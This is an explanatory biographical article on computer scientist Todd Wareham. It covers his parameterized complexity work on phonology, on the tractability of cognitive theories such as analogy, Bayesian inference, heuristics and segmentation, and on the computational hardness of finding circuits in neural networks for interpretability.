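# Todd Wareham: complexity theorist of language, cognition and AI

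## Who is Todd Wareham, and what did his doctoral work show?

H. Todd Wareham is a professor of computer science at Memorial University of Newfoundland, in St. John's, Canada. He works in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory any method needs to solve a given problem. His speciality is parameterized complexity, which also tries to identify which features of a hard problem make it hard. He has applied it to theories of language, models of human thought and artificial neural networks. In 2024 several of his collaborators used complexity theory to argue that nobody can feasibly build human-level AI by learning from data. Wareham did not co-write that paper.

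### Career

Wareham took his first three degrees at Memorial. According to his CV on the university's website, he finished an honours degree in computer science in 1985 and a second bachelor's degree, in linguistics, in 1986. William Day supervised his honours project and his 1993 master's thesis, which examined how hard it is to work out the evolutionary tree of a group of species from data about them. In January 1994 Wareham began a doctorate at the University of Victoria under Michael Fellows, who had developed parameterized complexity with Rod Downey. He completed the doctorate in June 1999, after eighteen months as a postdoctoral fellow in Tao Jiang's computational biology group at McMaster University.

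His doctorate combined his two undergraduate subjects. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Systematic Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Computational Phonology* (1999), Wareham thanked the Memorial linguist who had taught him phonology and supervised his unfinished dissertation on Russian word stress. He traced the thesis topic to a 1992 workshop on human language at Princeton.

Memorial hired him as an assistant professor in August 1999 and made him a full professor in September 2016. *Todd Wareham's Home Page*, last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives his address as the Department of Computer Science. He and several colleagues taught the course Topics in Artificial Intelligence each winter from 2023 to 2026. Since 2014 he has also held a teaching fellowship in psychology and artificial intelligence at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands. He gave guest lectures there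 on cognition and complexity most springs between 2009 and 2019.

### Hard problems, and what makes them hard

Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the longest it can take on any input of size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This is the usual formal standard for an efficient algorithm. A running time of 2ⁿ falls far short of it, because each item added to the input doubles the work.

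Thousands of problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Many of them belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. Wareham adopted the working hypothesis that P and NP differ, because almost fifty years of research had produced no such algorithm.

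Theorists prove hardness by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose problem A is known to be NP-hard, and someone finds a quick way to turn any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Then a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A, so B is NP-hard too.

Wareham thought it could be premature to give up on exact answers and settle for approximations, as programmers often do when they learn that their problem is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem has no algorithm that is fast on every large input. But it may still have one whose running time rises steeply only as some particular feature of the input grows, and that feature may be small in practice.

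The vertex cover problem shows how much this can matter. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the vertices are junctions, guards standing at the junctions in a cover could watch every corridor. The problem is NP-hard. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible covers of 10 vertices, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than eight million years to try them all.

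A better method starts from any uncovered edge. One of its two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm splits into two branches and adds a different end in each. Each branch then picks another uncovered edge and splits again. After ten choices the cover is full, so there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches. At about 1,000 steps each, that makes roughly a million steps, which take a fraction of a second. The number of branches still grows exponentially, but only with the size of the cover. A cover of ten vertices needs at most 1,024 branches even in a graph with a million vertices, whereas a cover of 100 could need 2¹⁰⁰, far too many for this method.

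The parameter here is the size of the cover. In general, a parameter is a measurable feature of a problem's input or output. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where c is a constant and f can be any function of k, however fast it grows. Such an algorithm can be much faster than one that takes nᵏ steps, even when k and n are modest. In his doctoral proposal, *Systematic Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Computational Biology and Linguistics*, Wareham gave the example of k = 10 and n = 1,000, for which 2ᵏn³ is about 10¹² steps and nᵏ is 10³⁰.

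Some problems appear to have no such algorithm. One is clique, the problem of finding k vertices that are all joined to one another. *Interval number for tournaments in P3-convexity* (2026) notes that clique is the classic complete problem for a class called W[1], so it is among the hardest problems in that class. A problem at least as hard as everything in W[1] is W[1]-hard, the parameterized counterpart of NP-hard. According to *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026), researchers widely accept that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable, though this too is a conjecture. W[2] and further classes above W[1] contain problems that seem harder still.

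The reductions also have to be stricter. If 10 vertices cover every edge of a 1,000-vertex graph, no edge can join any two of the other 990. In a new graph that has edges exactly where the old one had none, those 990 vertices form a clique. This reduction from vertex cover to clique works for proving NP-hardness, but it turns a parameter of 10 into one of 990, which depends on the size of the graph. A parameterized reduction must keep the new parameter within some function of the old one. That is why vertex cover can be fixed-parameter tractable while clique is W[1]-hard, although the two problems are equally hard in the classical theory.

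### Intractability maps

A problem that is hard for each of two parameters separately may be tractable for the two together. The thesis therefore proposed a systematic analysis, in which the analyst lists the parameters of interest and determines whether the problem is tractable for each non-empty subset of them. Five parameters give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 subsets. Wareham credited the idea to a colleague, Michael Hallett, who wanted to apply parameterized complexity to real data.

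Wareham called this table an intractability map. A few well-chosen proofs can fill in most of it, so nobody has to prove 31 separate theorems. If an algorithm confines the explosion to some set of parameters, it also confines it to any larger set that includes them. It follows that if a problem is hard for a set of parameters, it is hard for every smaller set drawn from it.

He illustrated this with the longest common subsequence problem, which biologists use in comparing DNA. Given a collection of strings, the task is to find a string of a given length whose symbols appear in all of them in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Wareham, Fellows and others had analyzed how three parameters affect the problem's difficulty.

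| Parameters besides alphabet size | Alphabet size not a parameter | Alphabet size also a parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard | Hard: NP-hard even with two symbols |
| Number of strings | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Length of the common string | W[1]-hard | Tractable |
| Both | W[1]-hard | Tractable |

Two of the entries imply others. Hardness for the number of strings and the length together implies hardness for each alone. The entry above the bottom right corner is tractable because, with a small alphabet and a short target, a computer can list every possible target string and test each one. This implies that the corner entry is tractable too.

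Wareham saw two uses for such maps. Someone with a practical problem can check which parameters are small in their own data and use the map to choose a suitable algorithm. And when a model of a natural process is intractable but the process itself clearly runs fast, the map shows which features of the model cause the trouble, so the modeller can revise them. He acknowledged that a map covers only the parameters somebody thought to include, and that a "tractable" entry means an algorithm exists, though f(k) may be too large for it to be useful.

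### Five theories of phonology

Wareham had proposed to map problems about evolutionary trees as well as language, but his finished thesis deals with phonology, the part of linguistics that relates a word's mental (lexical) form to its spoken (surface) form. The English plural ending, for example, is an *s* sound in "mops" and a *z* sound in "mobs". Speakers make the same choice for invented words such as "grikip" and "grikib", which they cannot have memorised, so they must be applying a general procedure. A theory of phonology describes that procedure and raises two computational problems. Encoding takes a lexical form to a surface form, and decoding does the reverse.

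Wareham analysed both problems in five theories that span about thirty years. Simplified Segmental Grammars are a simplified version of the rewriting rules that Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle proposed in 1968. A second family of systems expresses such rules as finite-state transducers, which read one string and write another, and chains them together. The KIMMO system runs such transducers side by side, each checking a pairing of lexical and surface forms. Declarative Phonology replaces rules with constraints that every form must satisfy, while Optimality Theory uses constraints that a form may violate, though violations count against it.

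By the 1990s most phonologists preferred constraints to rules. Wareham thought this was partly because the older rule systems required a lot of computation, and many people expected the simpler constraint systems to require little. He called such faith "very sadly misplaced".

### Optimality Theory in detail

In Optimality Theory, a generator takes a lexical form and produces a set of candidate forms. A ranked list of constraints then determines the winner, with lower constraints mattering only when candidates tie on everything above them. One of Wareham's examples has three candidates and three constraints. The first candidate loses because it breaks the top constraint three times, while the other two break it once each. The third candidate then beats the second because it breaks the second constraint less severely. If the bottom constraint moves to the top, the first candidate wins because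 it alone never breaks that constraint. Linguists use such re-rankings to explain how languages differ.

To analyse the theory Wareham had to simplify it. His generator only fills in symbols that the lexical form leaves open, and never inserts or deletes any. Each constraint is a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and remembers nothing but its current state. The encoding problem becomes a yes-or-no question: given a lexical form and a ranked set of constraints, do the winning candidates break no constraint at all? He chose six parameters:

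- the number of constraints
- the window, meaning how many neighbouring symbols a constraint can inspect at once
- the length of the given form
- the largest number of states in any constraint's automaton
- the number of different visible symbols, which stand for what speakers pronounce
- the number of different hidden symbols, which stand for structure that speakers work out but do not pronounce, such as the division into syllables

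His hardness proofs start from another problem about automata, which asks whether there is a string of length k that every machine in a given collection accepts. The reduction turns each machine into a constraint. The lexical form becomes a row of k blanks, each with one hidden and one visible symbol, and the window covers the whole row. The candidates that break no constraint are then exactly the strings that all the machines accept. The number of constraints, the window size and the length of the form depend only on the number of machines and k, so the automata problem's hardness for those two parameters carries over to encoding. Encoding is W[1]-hard for the three parameters together, even with a single visible symbol, so keeping words short and constraints few and narrow is not enough to make it tractable.

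Wareham's proof holds for any ranking of the constraints. It shows that satisfying many constraints at once is already hard, even without the counting and comparing of violations that make Optimality Theory look like an optimisation problem.

Encoding is fixed-parameter tractable when the window and the two alphabet sizes are taken together as parameters. The algorithm builds a graph whose vertices are all the window-length strings of symbols that could occur at each position in the word. It joins two strings if one can follow the other, and labels the connection with the violations it would incur. A standard shortest-path method then finds the best route from one end of the word to the other, which spells out the winning candidate. If h and v are the sizes of the hidden and visible alphabets and w is the window, the exponential part of the running time is (hv)²ʷ. The length of the word and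 the number of constraints enter only as small powers. With five symbols of each kind and a window of three, the exponential part alone is about 244 million. Wareham expected the algorithm to do much better than its bound in practice, since a lexical form often has many of its symbols already fixed.

Six parameters have 63 non-empty subsets. In Wareham's finished map for encoding, 21 of these are tractable and 37 are hard, and he left 5 unresolved. Encoding is hard when the window is the only parameter, which led him to suggest that constraints with unlimited windows might give the theory too much computational power. Earlier researchers had a polynomial-time method for learning a language's ranking from complete forms, including their hidden structure. Wareham proved that this task becomes NP-hard when the learner gets only surface forms, which is closer to what a child hears.

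### The overall finding

Encoding and decoding are NP-hard in all five theories, and the maps resemble one another closely. It made little difference whether a theory used rules or constraints, or whether it had one, two or many levels of representation. Wareham traced the difficulty to two things the theories share. One is the amount and make-up of the structure that the given form leaves undetermined, which can contain a hard problem. The other is the complexity of the relation between forms that the rules or constraints jointly define. He concluded that linguists had been wrong to recommend a theory on computational grounds because it had fewer levels.

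The evidence for this is strong because the results are theorems, but they concern simplified versions of the theories and worst cases. Real languages may be easier to process. Wareham himself pointed to a study of Finnish in which a KIMMO program decoded words in time almost proportional to their length, although decoding in KIMMO is NP-hard in general. He suggested looking for features of actual languages that stay small and would explain this speed. He told descriptive linguists that the results should not affect their work. He hoped instead to persuade computational linguists to stop looking for an efficient theory and ask why phonology is so hard to compute.

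He was equally careful about drawing conclusions about the human mind from complexity theory. In 1999 he attributed the apparent conflict between the intractability of language processing and the speed at which people do it to a bad comparison. Complexity theory describes the worst case for a general-purpose computer as inputs grow without limit, while a brain is a very different machine that handles short and perhaps typical inputs. He called the assumption that the two correspond "particularly insidious".

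### Other work

Wareham has used the same method in many other fields, as Memorial's list of his *Publications (by area)* shows. In computational biology he has worked on aligning sequences, finding common substrings and reconstructing evolutionary trees. He helped develop Phon, a program that linguists use to study how children acquire the sounds of their language. With Patricia Evans and Rhonda Chaytor he found conditions that make it tractable to anonymise a data set by blanking out entries. An early robotics paper with Marco Cesati dealt with planning a robot's movements around obstacles. The problem proved hard when parameterized by the number of joints, which had looked like an ideal parameter because commercial robot arms had fewer than seven. More recently he and Andrew Vardy have studied how hard it is to design swarms of simple robots that build things together. Cognitive science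 is the longest section of the list, with 42 entries, including a 2019 textbook with Iris van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Mark Blokpoel, and his recent papers on neural networks with Federico Adolfi and Martina Vilas.

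## What has he argued about the limits of human cognition?

The earliest publication on cognition that Memorial University of Newfoundland lists for Wareham is a 1996 workshop paper on the role of parameterized complexity in cognitive modelling. He has done most of his later work in this field with Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University. Michael Fellows, Wareham's doctoral supervisor, had helped her come from the Netherlands to Victoria, where she wrote her dissertation.

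That dissertation, van Rooij's *Tractable Cognition* (2003), deals with what she called the tractable cognition thesis. Psychologists often describe a mental capacity as a function that turns inputs into outputs. Face recognition, for example, turns an image into a name. Brains have limited time and memory, so the thesis holds that a function can describe a human capacity only if a system could compute it with realistic amounts of both. On this view, a theory that requires more must be wrong, at least as it stands.

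The usual version of the thesis counts a function as tractable only if some algorithm computes it in polynomial time. Van Rooij proposed a looser version that also admits functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. This partly answers a worry Wareham raised in 1999, that we can learn little about brains from worst cases. Under the looser version, a theory can be acceptable even if the computation it proposes would be impractically slow on inputs that people never encounter.

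### Testing a theory

The neuroscientist David Marr separated what a mind computes from how it computes it. Wareham and his colleagues analyse what it computes. A proof that a function is NP-hard applies to every algorithm for that function. Timing a computer program cannot support a conclusion about every algorithm, because another program might be faster on the same inputs.

*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014), which Wareham co-wrote, sets out the method in a few steps. Once a theorist has defined a capacity as an exact function, the analyst checks whether the function is intractable. If it is, the analyst looks for parameters that plausibly stay small in normal life and tests whether the function is tractable when they do. If there are no such parameters, the theorist has to revise the theory.

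*Cognition and Intractability*, the 2019 textbook Wareham wrote with van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel and Johan Kwisthout, covers the mathematics involved. Kwisthout had written his doctoral thesis on the complexity of probabilistic networks, which many models of reasoning use. Blokpoel has worked with the others on how people communicate and infer one another's goals.

### A worked case: analogy

People often understand something new by comparing it with something familiar. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, in which people find such analogies by matching relations. In both the atom and the solar system, one thing attracts another that revolves around it, even though an electron does not look like a planet. Wareham and van Rooij have studied the theory repeatedly,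 including in a 2011 paper with Patricia Evans on solving problems by analogy.

Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, represented each situation as a network. Objects, such as the sun and a planet, are at the bottom. Predicates, such as "attracts", are above them, with arrows to the things they relate. A predicate can also relate other predicates, as when "cause" links "attracts" to "revolves around".

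The input is two such networks, and the output is the best consistent mapping between them. A consistent mapping pairs each item with at most one item in the other network, and if it pairs two predicates, it also pairs the things they relate. One mapping is better than another if it matches relatively more higher-order predicates, which are those further up the network.

There are 13,327 possible mappings between two networks of six items each. With 18 items each, there are more mappings than seconds since the universe began. A large number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard, but earlier papers had shown that this one is NP-hard.

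A comparison with the clique problem shows why. Suppose one network has k objects and a "linked" predicate for every pair. A second network represents any given graph, with an object for each vertex and a "linked" predicate for each edge. A mapping can match every predicate in the first network only if the graph contains a clique of k vertices. A fast way to find the best analogy would therefore also find cliques quickly. The first network depends only on k, so the problem stays hard even when one network is small.

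Van Rooij and her co-authors then tested which parameters make the problem tractable.

| Parameters | Tractable when they are small? |
|---|---|
| Height of the networks, items per predicate, repeats of the same label, and predicates that come under other predicates, all taken together | No |
| Flatness (number of items divided by height) | No |
| Number of items in the smaller network | No |
| Number of items in the larger network | Yes, but only because the whole input is then small |
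| Number of objects | Yes |

Some of these results contradicted earlier guesses. A well-known program for finding analogies ran slowly when it compared a composer leading an orchestra with a general leading an army, and faster when it compared the solar system with the atom. Its developers suspected that flat networks caused the slowness, since the composer and general networks have only one level of predicates. But the problem remains hard even when flatness is small, so flatness cannot be the source of the difficulty.

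The number of objects better explains the difference in speed. The networks in the two examples are about the same size, with 9 to 11 items each, but the slow example has six objects on each side and the fast one has two. There are 7 ways to pair two objects with two others if any can be left unpaired, and 13,327 ways for six. Once an algorithm has paired the objects, it can work up to the predicates, because two predicates can match only if the things they relate also match.

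Some psychologists had argued that working memory limits how many things a person can relate in a single predicate. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that such a limit alone would not make analogy tractable.

The proofs are sound, but applying them to human minds requires more evidence. The result about objects explains the behaviour of one program on two examples. If structure-mapping theory is right about people, experiments should show that they either stick to analogies with few objects or get much worse at them as the number of objects rises.

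### Does approximation solve the problem?

In a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued that approximation is not enough to rescue an intractable theory of the mind. Defenders of such theories often reply that the mind only approximates the answer. This reply is common among psychologists who use Bayesian models, in which people reason by working out how probable various hypotheses are.

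Their example is a calculation that many Bayesian models include. The input is a set of yes-or-no hypotheses, some observations, and a network that records how these depend on one another. The output is the most probable combination of answers given the observations. A doctor might observe a fever and a rash and want the likeliest combination of illnesses. With 30 possible illnesses, there are about a billion combinations. Finding the most probable one is NP-hard.

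Whether approximation is easier depends on what the approximate answer has to achieve. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest possible is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability reaches a fixed level, however low. Other researchers had proved both results in the 1990s.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues later discussed two more kinds of approximation. The first is an explanation that resembles the best one in its details, but finding such an explanation is also NP-hard. The second is a method that uses chance and returns exactly the right answer with high probability. If a widely held conjecture is true, no efficient method can do this for any NP-hard problem.

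Kwisthout and his co-authors accepted that Bayesian modellers' approximate algorithms often run fast and give good answers. But they argued that such algorithms must be working on a restricted set of inputs, and that the model should specify which ones. One restriction known to work is low treewidth, which roughly means that the network's connections are close to those of a branching tree. An algorithm can then find the exact answer efficiently. A modeller who shows that human knowledge in some domain has this form has a tractable theory of that domain.

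This reply refutes the general claim that approximation makes Bayesian models tractable, but it does not show that approximation fails for any particular model. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that some probability distributions are easy to sample from even though nobody can compute them efficiently. The letter allows for such cases, but its authors want modellers to prove that their model is one.

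### Do people only behave "as if" they calculate?

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, prominent supporters of such models, have defended them in a different way. They use rational analysis, the psychologist John Anderson's method for working out the best possible behaviour for someone with given goals in a given environment. They argued that people need not calculate this behaviour. Just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, people may act only as if they had done the calculation.

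Van Rooij, Cory Wright, Kwisthout and Wareham considered five things that "as if" could mean:

- **The mind does not compute at all.** Some researchers have claimed that physical systems such as soap bubbles solve NP-hard problems quickly, but these claims have not held up. Even quantum computers are not known to do it.
- **The computation is unconscious or unlike ordinary calculation.** NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, so this makes no difference.
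- **Evolution or learning did the work in advance.** People understand sentences and solve problems that neither they nor their ancestors ever met, so evolution cannot have stored all the answers.
- **People use heuristics**, which are quick rules that sometimes give a different answer from the full calculation.
- **People approximate**, which runs into the results above.

Their most interesting argument is about heuristics. Suppose that, according to a theory, people compute a function f, but they actually use a heuristic. If f is intractable, the heuristic must give a different answer from f on infinitely many inputs. The theory and the heuristic make conflicting predictions for those inputs, so an experiment that confirms one will refute the other. If people do use the heuristic, the correct theory is that they compute the heuristic's function.

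This is right if the theory is meant to describe the capacity exactly. But scientists often use idealised models that they know are wrong in some cases, and these models can still explain a lot. The four authors partly accepted this. They allowed that an intractable function can serve as a temporary working hypothesis, as long as somebody eventually finds out what people really compute. They also offered a meaning of "as if" that they found acceptable, in which people compute a tractable function that gives the same answers as f on normal inputs. The two sides may therefore be closer than they seem, though they still disagree about whether a modeller has to specify what "normal" means.

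Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from the same kind of proofs. *When We Study the Ability to Attend* treats them as a reason to look for approximations, good-enough heuristics and ways of dividing the inputs into easier groups. Wareham and his colleagues recommend something close to the last of these.

### Where would good heuristics come from?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues base their theory of cognition on heuristics rather than treating them as a fallback. They propose that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that work well in the right surroundings. For example, people can guess who will win a tennis match by picking the player they have heard of. Each rule takes little computation, so the theory seems to avoid intractability.

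In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), Wareham and his co-authors asked how people could have acquired a good toolbox of heuristics in the first place. They described an environment as a list of situations, each defined by which events are present and which actions are satisfactory. In their model, a heuristic is a short ordered list of rules such as "if the stranger is smiling, trust them", with a default action if no rule applies. Another list of this kind determines which heuristic to use. The quality of a toolbox is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action.

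The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size whose quality reaches some minimum. With ten possible actions and 40 possible events there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. The problem is also NP-hard, and the paper showed that this remains true under conditions that might have been expected to help:

- The minimum can be as low as anyone likes, provided it is above zero.
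- There can be a guarantee that a good enough toolbox exists.
- The environment can change by only one event, situation or action at a time, starting from a toolbox that already works.
- There can be only two actions, with exactly one of them satisfactory in each situation.
- The toolbox can contain a single heuristic.

A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, so a process that only makes small improvements can get stuck with a poor one. This result about gradual change is perhaps the most surprising, because it seems natural that evolution could keep up by making small adjustments.

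Rich and colleagues responded to the objection that people plainly do use heuristics successfully, so this ability must have evolved somehow. They answered that researchers choose the examples, and that it is not hard to find a task on which a given rule does well. They also rejected an appeal to luck. A coin that lands tails 100 times in a row could be fair, but that would be a poor explanation of the result.

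The coin comparison is weaker than it looks. An NP-hardness proof shows that no efficient process finds a good toolbox in every possible environment, but it does not give the chance of finding one in the environment where humans evolved. That environment may have been an easy one, in which case humans did not need great luck.

The philosopher Richard Samuels has made a more general version of this objection. He argued that almost every interesting problem is intractable in the worst case, so worst-case intractability mainly picks out problems that are irrelevant to a theory of cognition. Rich and her co-authors agreed that the hard cases might never arise in real life, but replied that a theory should then specify what rules them out, and that complexity analysis can help identify this.

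Worst-case proofs cannot show that people lack a toolbox or do not reason in a Bayesian way, and the authors said they had not refuted the toolbox theory. But the proofs do seem to show that the theory is incomplete. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had criticised Bayesian models for being intractable, and they now need to fix a similar problem in their own account.

### A problem that turned out to be easy

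The same method can show that a supposed difficulty does not exist. To understand speech, a listener has to divide a continuous stream of sound into pieces such as words. People divide music and other people's actions in a similar way. Many researchers assumed that this is computationally hard because a sequence can be divided in so many ways. Some suggested that the brain copes by limiting how long the pieces can be.

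In *Computational Complexity of Segmentation*, Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij (2022) found that both ideas were mistaken. In their version of the problem, the input is a sequence and a function that scores each possible piece. The output is the division with the highest total score.

A sequence of N items has N − 1 places where a boundary could go, so it can be divided in 2ᴺ⁻¹ ways. For 100 items, that is about 6 × 10²⁹. The number still grows exponentially if the length of the pieces is limited. Even if no piece can be longer than two items, 100 items can be divided in about 6 × 10²⁰ ways.

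Yet the problem is solvable in polynomial time without any such limits. A sequence of 100 items has very many possible divisions but only 5,050 possible pieces. The proof turns each piece into a vertex of a graph, joins pieces that overlap, and applies a known fast algorithm for graphs of that kind. The result can also be explained more simply. To find the best division of the first ten items, an algorithm can try each possible last piece and add its score to the best score for whatever comes before it. Those earlier scores have already been computed, so the algorithm can find the best division without listing them all.

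This removes one reason for thinking that the brain must restrict the length of the pieces, though it may still do so for other reasons, such as limited memory. The result also depends on the assumptions that the brain can score each piece quickly and that a piece's score does not depend on its neighbours. Adolfi and colleagues suggested that any computational difficulty may lie in the processes that guide the placing of boundaries. They left open whether the problem becomes harder when the brain has to divide several streams of information that arrive mixed together.

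## What did he and his co-authors prove about understanding neural networks?

In 2024 Wareham and two co-authors published their first paper applying complexity theory to artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps it follows, so even its developers may not know how it arrives at an answer. The three researchers asked how much computation it would take to work that out.

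Wareham's co-authors were Federico Adolfi, the first author of the segmentation paper, and Martina Vilas, a computer scientist at Goethe University Frankfurt who had studied how image-recognition networks work internally. Adolfi had begun the project in his 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Bristol. Their 2024 paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting dealt with the limits of reverse-engineering neural networks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) expanded on the dissertation and the 2024 paper. It was a spotlight presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

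### What circuit discovery is for

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and their connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. For example, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible circuit for recognising crocodiles, with parts that detect scales, sharp teeth and long snouts. Circuit discovery is the search for such subsets. It relies on the hypothesis that small groups of neurons carry out many of a network's abilities, and that people could study these groups one at a time.

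AI safety researchers want this because testing a system's behaviour covers only the situations the testers think of. If they could find the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, they might monitor it or switch it off. Other researchers hope to use circuits to find security weaknesses, shrink networks or compare them with brains.

Searching for circuits by hand takes too long in a large network, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Such methods have found interesting circuits, but different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and some circuits stop matching the network on new inputs. Better algorithms might fix this, unless finding circuits is too hard for any efficient algorithm.

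### Small circuits are hard to find

Adolfi and his co-authors analysed multilayer perceptrons, which are networks whose neurons are arranged in successive layers. Each neuron adds up the weighted signals from the layer before it, plus a constant called its bias. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise, it passes on zero. The network's output is a row of zeros and ones.

A sufficient circuit still gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the useful question is whether a circuit with at most a given number of neurons is sufficient. A circuit is locally faithful if it matches the network on particular inputs, and globally faithful if it matches on every possible input. The difference can matter in practice. In a similar problem about removing inputs rather than neurons, Simas (2026),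 in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found that a digit-recognition program needed 11 of its 16 image blocks to keep its answers on the test data, but 15 to keep them on all possible inputs.

A network of 100 neurons contains about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of 10 neurons. A computer checking a billion subsets per second would need almost five hours to check them all. For a network of 1,000 neurons, it would need millions of years, as in the vertex cover example. But as the segmentation paper showed, a problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy, so Wareham and his co-authors had to prove that this one is hard.

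Their proof starts from the clique problem. It turns any graph into a network with one neuron for each vertex and one for each edge, plus an input neuron and an output neuron. The input neuron switches on all the vertex neurons. An edge neuron fires only if the neurons for both its ends fire. The output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons fire, which is the number of edges in a clique of k vertices.

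Suppose k is 4 and the full network's output neuron fires. A circuit that still makes it fire needs at least six edge neurons, along with the vertex neurons for their ends. If the circuit can have only 12 neurons, including the input and output neurons, at most four can be vertex neurons. Four vertices can have six edges among them only if every pair is connected. The circuit therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of four vertices, so a fast way to find small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

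This makes the local problem NP-hard. It is also in NP, since a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on the given input, so it is NP-complete. A computer can therefore efficiently translate it into satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true. Programmers have developed satisfiability solvers that often work well in practice, although they can be very slow in the worst case.

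The global problem is complete for the class Σp2. Problems in this class involve deciding whether there is something that passes a test in every one of a possibly very large number of cases. Here the cases are the possible combinations of input values, and a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, so even checking a single proposed circuit can be hard. Theorists believe that Σp2 is larger than NP. If it is, the global problem can't be efficiently translated into satisfiability.

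Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit appears to match a network but fails outside the test data. The simplest explanation is that researchers tested the circuit on too few inputs. The theorem helps explain why they cannot easily rule out such failures by checking every input.

### Shallow networks and approximate answers

The network in the clique proof has only four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and all its non-zero weights are 1. Its largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when all these features are parameters together. Circuits can be hard to find even in a shallow network, because the network can still be very wide.

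Limiting both depth and width does make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the size of the whole network. An algorithm can then try every subset of neurons. This is little help with a real network, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Wareham and his co-authors extended their results to other combinations of parameters using the two rules from his 1999 thesis for filling in an intractability map.

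They also considered five kinds of approximation:

- finding a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one
- getting as close to the smallest size as the user likes, in percentage terms, by spending more time
- using a fast algorithm that is wrong on only a small number of inputs
- using a fast algorithm that makes random choices and is right with high probability
- using an algorithm that is always right and is fast with high probability

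If widely held conjectures are true, none of these is possible in general for finding the smallest sufficient circuit. The proofs for the last three use an argument from Wareham's 2022 paper on designing teams of simple agents.

The results do not cover every kind of approximation. Ruling out the second kind does not by itself rule out an algorithm whose circuits are always at most, say, twice the smallest size. All five kinds also require a correct circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, while practical methods usually allow small differences. Wareham and his co-authors named allowing such differences as a topic for future work.

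### Questions with fast answers

The paper also contains positive results. The most important concerns quasi-minimal circuits. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that removing it changes the circuit's output. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and has at least one known breaking point, but may also contain neurons that do nothing useful.

Finding such a circuit for given inputs takes only polynomial time. In a network of 100 neurons, an algorithm can remove neurons one by one until the output changes, which takes at most 100 steps. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is the breaking point.

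Wareham and his co-authors give a faster algorithm. In a network of 100 neurons, removing the neurons one at a time, in any order, produces a sequence of 101 networks from full to empty. The algorithm tests the middle network. If the output is still right, it searches the smaller networks next, and otherwise the larger ones. After about seven tests, it finds two neighbouring networks that differ by a single neuron, where one gives the right output and the other doesn't.

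Both versions work only if the empty network fails, because otherwise the output might never change. The authors assume it does, which is correct if a network without neurons counts as having no output. The assumption might be wrong if the analyst always keeps the output neuron, because its bias alone could produce the right answer.

A more serious weakness is that the circuit can be very large. If the first neuron removed is essential, the one-by-one method returns the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest first removing the neurons that seem least important, which may give smaller circuits but does not guarantee them.

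They argue that Conmy's algorithm works as well as it does because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its circuits often match the network on test data but contain unnecessary parts. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems do not fully establish it. The hardness proofs for minimal circuits apply when the circuit's size is limited. Wareham and his co-authors left open whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of any size.

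Another easy task is finding "gnostic neurons", which respond to one concept and not to others. The user supplies two sets of inputs, such as pictures with and without dogs, and asks for at least a given number of neurons that respond strongly to every input in the first set and to none in the second. A computer can test each neuron separately instead of searching through combinations, so with 100 neurons and 1,000 pictures it only has to check 100,000 responses.

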